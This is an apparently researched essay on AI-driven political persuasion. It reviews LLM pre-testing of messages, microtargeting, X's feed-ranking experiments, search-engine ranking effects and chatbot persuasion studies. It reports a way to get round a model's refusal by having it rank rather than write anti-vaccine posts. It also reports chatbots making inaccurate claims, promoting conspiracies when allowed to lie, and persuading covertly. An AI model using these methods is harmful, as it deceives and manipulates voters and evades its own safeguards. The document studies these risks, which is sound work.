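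Making the simulated population larger doesn't solve this. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million simulated personas, but if they all share a bias, adding more reduces random error but not the bias. The average answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error one would get from polling ten randomly chosen people.

### Trying out messages before anyone sees them

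An error of that size would be much larger than the effect of most political messages. Comparing two messages is easier, because a bias that affects both reactions equally cancels out in the difference between them.

For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate the participants' responses under each condition and used the differences between conditions to forecast the effects. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled guesses of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just recalling results. The working paper behind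 the article, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of experiments.

GPT-4 overestimated the effects. In a commentary on the article, Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, put the overestimate at roughly twofold. That is a serious fault for a scientist measuring how much a message matters, but much less of a problem for a controller choosing among messages, because doubling every estimate leaves their order unchanged.

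A more important weakness is that the correlations were lower in 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once, although they were still comparable to those of expert forecasters. A controller would be doing something close to a megastudy, comparing many variations on the same appeal. The correlation in the main set was probably high partly because those experiments differed so much from one another.

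Even a poor forecaster can be useful to someone with many messages to choose from. Suppose a controller has a language model write 1,000 messages whose true effects average 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of the 1,000 should be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Picking the message with the highest forecast then gives an expected effect of:

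2 + (correlation between forecast and true effect) × 3.2 × 1

The chosen message would gain about 4.7 points if the correlation were 0.85 and about 3 points if it were 0.3. Even 3 points is 50% more than a message picked at random would gain. The controller could then try the top 20 messages on small groups of real users and keep the most effective one.

The same method can get around a chatbot's refusals. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still rank posts that other people wrote.

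None of this requires control of a leading model, since Ashokkumar and colleagues obtained similar correlations with open-weight models. A propagandist can therefore sift messages nearly as well as OpenAI or Google can. But the companies also have an audience, and can see how it reacts and correct their forecasts. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) cites evidence that language models' survey answers can change with the order and labels of the options, so a simulated test could mislead its user by favoring a message because of its formatting.

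### Does it help to know the individual?

The controller can also microtarget, which means choosing or writing a different message for each person or small group instead of looking for one good message for everyone. Political campaigns widely believe that this works. Language models make it cheap because they can write a new version for every reader.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which reports two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on what schools should teach. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view. Some people received a single generic message, and others received a message that used what they had said about themselves at the start of the survey. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. It argued directly with one group and asked the other questions meant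 to draw out each person's own reasons for changing position.

All four approaches generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with a control group, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one. However, the researchers calculated that they could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 points, which is around half the size of the effects themselves. The experiments therefore rule out that tailoring multiplies a message's effect, but it could still increase the effect by a fifth or a quarter. The generic message also relied on one piece of personal information, because GPT-4 had to know which side each participant was on to argue for the other.

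Earlier work points broadly the same way. Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested messages in advance and used machine learning to choose those that worked best on particular demographic groups, according to Argyle and colleagues, who place the results among the "more muted and conditional" ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had a language model write tailored political messages and found little gain from the tailoring. A much larger study in *Science* in 2025 found a small gain.

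Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or ideology did better than unmatched ones. But according to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the study measured how persuasive people found the messages and how much they would pay or donate, and its topics included consumer marketing as well as politics. Matching may work better on a shopper with no fixed opinion about a product than on a voter with settled views on immigration. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls personalisation understudied, since most experiments have used the same kind of message for everyone.

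A little arithmetic shows why the gain might be small even if people do respond to different arguments. Suppose half of all voters move by 4 points after message A and by 2 points after message B, and the other half do the reverse. Sending everyone message A gains 3 points on average. Matching every voter to the right message gains 4. But if the controller's model puts only 60% of voters in the right half, the gain is:

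0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 points

For two groups of equal size, sorting 60% of people correctly corresponds to a correlation of 0.20, the figure for Peng and colleagues' twins. Sorting this poorly cuts the benefit from 1 point to 0.2 points, which is too small for an experiment of the usual size to detect.

Real sorting could be worse, because the controller has to predict how people differ in their response to a message, not just in their opinions. Microtargeting relies on an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing (the message) depends on another (the reader). *The AI interviewer* cites a project in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

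### Personalisation over several days

Most of these experiments involved one short message or conversation, far less contact than regular users have with a commercial chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had access to the previous days' conversations, a second had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

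People felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and more useful, but this happened equally in all three groups. Familiarity seemed to matter more than what the chatbot knew about them. No group went without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from answering the same survey questions five days in a row.

After the first session, both groups with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to be personal probably caused this. The gap had narrowed considerably by the last session.

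Two weaker findings suggest how personalisation could still help a controller over a longer period. The rate at which users revealed personal details grew faster when the chatbot had a memory, which would give its owner more information about them. In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, these users also accepted somewhat more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues had not planned these comparisons and did not correct them for the number of tests, so either result could be due to chance. The conversations were also about personal advice, and someone who welcomes a chatbot's view on a quarrel with a sister may be more guarded about its view on taxes.

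### Unpredictable lives and predictable averages

One objection to the idea of steering people by prediction is that their lives are very hard to predict. In the classic demonstration, published in 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams data on thousands of American families, with thousands of facts about each. The teams could use any method to predict how the children would be doing at 15, including their school grades and whether their families had been evicted. The best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. If so many teams with so much data couldn't accurately predict whether a family would be evicted, it seems unlikely that a company could predict someone's politics well enough to control them.

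The objection succeeds against the version of the worry in which a model knows each person well enough to find the words that will work on that person alone. The weak results for digital twins and microtargeting support the objection. But a controller who wants to change the result of a vote has an easier task, because they don't need to know which people a message will persuade. An insurer can similarly set its prices by estimating how many houses will burn down next year, without knowing which ones. A message that moves 10 million people by an average of 3 percentage points changes about 300,000 votes.

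Models are also better at predicting averages than individuals. On 133 questions from the studies by Peng and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the model's average answers and people's, even though the model was poor at telling individuals apart. A platform's owner can measure a message's average effect directly by showing it to a random sample of users.

A message's average effect can hide opposite reactions. If it wins over half its readers and alienates the other half, it achieves nothing overall, and a controller would need to know which readers would react which way. Argyle and colleagues found little sign of this problem, since the different approaches ranked much the same whatever opinion people started with. But every participant in their experiments had just read an argument against their own view, in a survey that paid them for their attention. The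 researchers expect the effect might shrink among the distractions of ordinary life, where a message in a feed competes with other posts.

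## Do the models that rank feeds and search results change political views?

The owner of a feed or search engine can influence people by changing which of other people's posts and pages they see first. Experiments have found that ranking can move some political views. The most relevant one took place in 2023 on X, Elon Musk's social network. Seven weeks of the ranked feed moved users' opinions on current issues to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. That is a third of the effect that Velez and colleagues measured for one openly persuasive conversation. X has changed its ranking system a good deal since, which limits how far the result applies today.

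### How X ranks posts now

X opens on a feed called "For You". According to the description X (2026) published with the feed's code in May, the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It drops duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A model with the same basic design as the chatbot Grok then estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying to or reporting the post, on each one that remains. The post's score is a weighted sum of these estimates, with positive weights for likes and reposts and negative weights for blocks and reports. The feed shows the posts with the highest scores after a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author.

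X published the weights in August, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and has kept changing them. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who studies each release, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −234 for a report. The penalty for "not interested", which users select to see less of something, grew from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in a recent release.

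A change of this size can reorder a feed. Suppose one post has an 8% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a "not interested" response, while a blander post has chances of 2% and 0.01%. If a like had a weight of 0.708 both before and after the change, the first post scored 0.013 in August and the bland post scored 0.010. Under the newer penalty, the first post scores 0.001 and the bland post scores 0.009. Neither weight refers to politics, but if political posts irritate more people than pet videos do, the larger penalty will reduce the amount of politics people see.

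The ranking in the 2023 experiment was different. When the company first published its code, in March of that year, a reply counted the same as 27 reposts and a like counted half as much as a repost, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The formula also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A post's audience also depends on the posts it competes with, so doubling its score doesn't double its audience.

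In October 2026 Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long users view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Because the feed keeps changing, its political tilt today could be stronger or weaker than in the experiment.

### The experiment on X

In 2023, any X user could choose between the For You feed and a chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first. This let Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each one to a feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The surveys before and after were completed by 4,965 people.

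Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people (76%) used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 (24%) used the chronological one. Random assignment kept some people in each group on their original feed and switched the rest to the other, which created two experiments. One tested the effect of turning the algorithm on, and the other tested the effect of turning it off.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
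|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Hold anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people's policy priorities that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. Views of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, changed more, by 7.4 points. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, or about 5 points on a question that divides people evenly. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true effect, ran from 0.04 to 0.21, so the effect is probably real but might be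 a third of that estimate or nearly twice as large.

The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how much warmer they felt toward their own party than toward the other. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues can change within weeks, while deeper political identities may take much longer. The experiment did not measure votes, so we can't tell from it whether the shift would have affected an election.

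Most of the change in views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, the feed mostly pushed people further in a direction they already favored.

### Why switching the algorithm off changed little

Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it moved the overall index by 0.017 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This part of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other, so it would almost certainly have detected an opposite effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

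Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people saw. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that each feed would show some participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones on both feeds, probably because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm changed the sources of posts more than their political leaning. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts on the chronological feed but 11.3% on the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

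The proposed explanation for the asymmetry is that people follow accounts the algorithm shows them, and still see those accounts' posts if they return to the chronological feed. Participants who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts, especially activists. Their chronological feeds, which the extension also recorded, contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Participants who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

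The table fits this account. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on answered much like people who had been using it all along, which is consistent with most of the change happening early and lasting. But the long-standing users had not been randomly assigned to their original feed, so their answers may have been similar for other reasons.

New follows probably explain only part of the shift. The share of people following at least one conservative account rose by less than 4 points, while anti-Zelensky views rose by more than 7. People who already followed conservatives may have added more of them, and the posts the algorithm kept showing must also have had some influence.

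The people who began on the chronological feed were also unusual because they had rejected X's default. They were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They could not rule out an unmeasured difference, such as a desire for control.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

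The best-known earlier evidence suggested that feed algorithms do not change political views. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, moving some to a chronological feed for three months and leaving the rest on the usual algorithmic one. The users who were moved spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content than the others, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

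The X experiment may explain why the findings differ. Meta's users had generally been on an algorithmic feed already, so the 2020 experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. Switching it off on X also had no detectable effect. If the algorithm had influenced Facebook users years earlier, partly through the accounts and pages they came to follow, three months without it might not have undone that influence.

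Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, quitting reduced reported support for Trump, but not by enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Another experiment from the Meta project is harder to explain this way. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut what users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on attitudes. If a steady supply of posts from like-minded accounts keeps people's views in place, cutting that supply should have had some effect. Perhaps the cut was too small, or people no longer need the posts to sustain opinions they have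 already formed. Or Facebook's feed may never have had much political effect. Nobody has tested what happens on Facebook when the algorithm is switched on for people who have long gone without it.

Meta's involvement also complicates the results. A company can change its algorithm during a study, and critics later argued in a letter to *Science* that Meta had done so around the 2020 election to reduce misinformation. If so, the feed used for comparison differed from Meta's usual one. Independent researchers such as Gauthier and colleagues have less reason to worry that a company will influence their study, but they are no better protected against unannounced changes to the algorithm.

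### Re-ranking posts on purpose

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes an experiment that changed only where certain political posts appeared in a feed, whereas switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users browsed with an extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved those posts down for some participants and up for others.

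People who saw less of this material felt warmer toward the opposing party, and people who saw more of it felt colder. Each shift was a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. The effect is small, and ten days is too short to show whether it lasts. But the experiment changed how people already using X's algorithm felt about the opposing party, while seven weeks of that algorithm had left such feelings unchanged.

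The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues comes closest of all the feed experiments to what someone who controlled a feed and had an aim would do. The researchers chose an outcome, used a model to find the posts likely to affect it, and changed where those posts appeared in the feed. They had to persuade each participant to install a browser extension, whereas X could make the same change for all its users at once.

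### Search rankings

Experiments on search engines have reported much larger effects. In *The search engine manipulation effect*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) had 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India research election candidates on a mock search engine. Some participants saw pages favouring one candidate at the top of their results, and others saw the same pages in a different order. The biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and some versions disguised the bias so well that participants showed no awareness of it.

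These percentages measure relative growth in the number of people who support the favoured candidate. If 50 of 100 participants preferred her before searching and 60 did afterwards, the shift is 20%, although her support rose by only 10 percentage points.

Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017) with 3,600 people from 39 countries. Preferences shifted by 39%, close to the 37% in an earlier experiment. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%. Only alternating the results, so that each candidate had equal prominence, eliminated the shift.

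An independent test found no effect of search result order on attitudes. Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics search results that were balanced overall but ranked with different degrees of bias. Attitudes changed by about the same amount however biased the ranking was. An unplanned analysis found that people tended to move toward the view most common among the results they examined. Ranking may therefore matter mainly when it changes which results people read, as it would on a real search engine with far more results than anyone opens.

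The large effects also come from favourable conditions. American participants in the original experiments chose between candidates in an Australian election, most knew little about them, and they gave their preferences right after searching. Suppose a real search engine could reproduce the 39% increase in support among undecided voters. Suppose also that these voters make up 5% of the electorate and half of them look up the candidates. If support starts at 50%, a 39% increase moves 19.5% of those who search, or about 0.5% of all voters. In a race at 50.5% to 49.5%, that would fall just short of changing the winner.

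Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of Google's actual results have found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which personalisation shows each user only views they already agree with. This doesn't rule out a slant that is the same for everyone, because a search engine that favoured one candidate in every user's results would create no filter bubbles.

### What an owner could do with the ranking

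None of these experiments shows that an owner tried to change anyone's views. The experiment on X took place about a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study showing that Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, favoured right-wing content long before Musk bought the company.

A ranking model can develop a political slant without anyone ordering it. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that X's model has learned to promote whatever gets reactions, and that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions by posting emotional and insulting content. In the data from 2023, posts on the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts on the chronological one, which is consistent with the first part of his argument. The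 data don't show why conservative posts gained more than liberal ones.

The experiments are also weak evidence that an owner could steer opinion at will. The weights in X's formula apply to actions, so raising the weight of a reply helps any post that provokes replies, whatever its politics. In the 2023 experiment, the algorithmic feed hardly changed Democrats' views, even though it showed them more conservative posts. But the experiment compared one existing algorithm with a chronological feed, so it gives only a lower bound on X's performative power, which is the most that the company could change by altering its ranking.

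To promote a chosen view more precisely, an owner would need to identify the posts that express it, as Piccardi and colleagues did with hostile ones. X already has much of the software needed for this. According to Mick, a Grok-based check labels posts that fish for replies, and according to X's own notes, predicted replies then stop counting toward those posts' scores. The code also contains a 70% cut, currently switched off, for strangers' posts with signs of what X calls "negativity". Adding a label for a political position would probably require little technical work, but these accounts contain no evidence that X has done so.

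Outsiders might notice such a label in the published code if X publishes everything it runs. In July, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the published code matches the code X runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X has also introduced a tool that shows people the labels on their own accounts and posts. The tool may help authors whose posts have lost their audience, but it doesn't show readers which posts they missed. Even Mick, who follows the code closely, could not confirm that the penalty for fishing for replies was in force, because the public version lacked the final switch.

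## How persuasive is a model in a political conversation?

Unlike the owner of a feed, who rearranges what other people have written, the owner of a chatbot can instruct it to argue. In experiments, about ten minutes of conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade moved people's agreement with a political position by roughly 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Champion debaters typing to the same kind of audience moved it by about 8 points. Most of the effect faded within ten months.

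*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. Compared with a control group, people moved an average of 9.4 points toward the chatbot's position.

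A 9-point rise in average agreement doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Experiments that count supporters, as Velez and colleagues did in their imagined ballot, can report much larger effects than experiments that average ratings, even if the conversations were equally persuasive.

A written message produces much of the effect of a conversation. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 10.5. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear gain from conversation with the older GPT-4, so conversation's advantage may depend on the model.

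### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Post-training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were probably the same size. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be much larger. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so outsiders can't tell what made the difference or whether anyone at the company intended it.

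Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models to persuade, which raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Training Meta's open-weight Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. Choosing among possible replies worked better. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to forecast how much a reply would shift the other person's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest forecast. This added 2.3 points to the Llama models' average effect of 7.3 points, but only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

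Prompting costs far less than training and raised the Llama models' average persuasiveness by nearly as much. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, or 27% more. Some techniques that political scientists recommend did worse than the basic instruction, including "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Personalisation added 0.4 points, in line with the weak results of the microtargeting experiments.

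Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation would move people by an average of 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points.

### True and false facts

The successful methods may all have worked by adding information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the versions they tested. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

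The extra claims were less reliable. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell to 62% when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which about 7 (30%) were inaccurate, while the average version made 5.6, of which about 1 (16%) was inaccurate.

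The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones, according to a release republished by The Good Men Project.

Accuracy matters more when the model is arguing for a false position. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Chatbots allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. Telling the chatbots to give only accurate information sharply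 reduced their ability to promote conspiracies.

Each side of an ordinary policy question usually has plenty of true facts to choose from, so a controller could require the chatbot to be completely accurate and still have it argue for only one side.

### Elections in three countries

Voters are harder to move on candidates they already know well. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 percentage points in her direction, about four times the effect of traditional advertising in earlier US elections, according to Science in Poland. In Canada the effect was nearly three times as large as in the US. Most Americans had probably settled their views of Trump and Harris long before the experiment.

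Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 21 people who had not planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot. The figure was one in 35 for the pro-Trump chatbot, and roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland.

Suppose a candidate trails by 49.5% to 50.5%, and a chatbot wins over one in 21 of the leader's supporters who talk to it. The race would be tied if about a fifth of the leader's supporters talked to it. But only about a third of the measured shift remained when the researchers contacted people again weeks later, according to PsyPost. If the conversations took place that long before the vote, the chatbot would need to reach about three-fifths of the leader's supporters.

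Facts again accounted for much of the effect, which fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the Canadian chatbots from citing facts and data. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. Two political communication researchers point out, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), that this happened despite instructions to be truthful. A chatbot can therefore mislead one side's audience more than the other's even if its owner has told it to be honest.

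Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, which may have made them more guarded than ordinary users. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning before the conversation gives people some protection. On the other hand, unlike ordinary users, participants were paid to keep talking about politics.

### Debaters and canvassers

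Models have only recently become more persuasive than people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found the two about equally persuasive on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

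All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The table shows the average change in agreement relative to a control group.

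| Persuader | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them question the AI, see which of their own conversations had been persuasive, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

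The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

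This supports the idea that persuasion depends on the amount of information, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the restriction changed the length, speed and content of messages together. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because coached debaters tied with an AI that made about 12 claims per conversation, while they made fewer than five, by the researchers' figures. The debaters' claims were evidently more persuasive individually, or they persuaded in other ways.

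The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. An owner who wanted a chatbot to mislead people could therefore expect few of them to notice during the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would donate real money. Eighteen canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children in earlier campaigns, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations for the charity. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence relative to a control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

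In a follow-up survey five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The people who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. People can talk to a chatbot every day, but these experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

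### From opinions to actions

Getting people to act may take different methods from changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and voting reform. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate page. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

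Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best approach, which let the model mix all the techniques. Having people plan when and how they would act also worked well, as did leading them from small commitments to larger ones.

The chatbot versions that changed the most minds were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that experiments on attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning seems right, but the lack of a correlation is weak evidence on its own, because the first experiment had only 15 versions and the second only eight, and the effects on signing in the second were all fairly close together.

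Effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and effects on opinion among those who did not, so whom a controller would want to reach depends on the goal. A message to Ana, the invented voter who was almost certain to vote yes, would be wasted in a referendum. But people like her are the best targets for a petition, a donation or perhaps turnout, and a controller needs only an ordinary prediction of who agrees with the cause to find them.

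### Differences between companies' models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, chatbots argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges or against a $15 minimum wage. The table shows the change in the share of participants who took the chatbot's side, so its figures can't be compared with the ratings above.

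| Persuader | College fees | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

Claude came first on both issues, and Claude models also led overall in the second experiment, which tested newer versions. But which company controls the chatbot matters less than whether the conversation takes place, because the best and worst models are only about 4 points apart, with a margin of error of 2 to 3 points on each figure.

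All the models were more persuasive than the videos, but the comparison is uneven. A video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The minimum-wage figure for the video also comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants.

Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. The instructions cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and helped the other three models only slightly, which is evidence against the idea that more facts always persuade more people. A prompt that makes one model more persuasive may make another less so, and a controller would have to test it.

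### Who could do this?

Researchers used leading models through ordinary commercial access, and in Chen and colleagues' first experiment the models agreed to argue the assigned position every time. A political campaign could do the same, so the experiments give little support to the claim that only a few companies could build a persuasive chatbot.

Persuading people may not require a leading model. In the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing the best of 12 replies raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of this size can run on a laptop, where its makers can't withdraw it or monitor its use.

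However, the small model relied on a scorer to pick its replies. The scorer was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could in principle have refused. Someone could train an open-weight model to do the scoring instead, but these results don't show how well that would work. The small model also remained about 3 points behind the newer GPT-4o.

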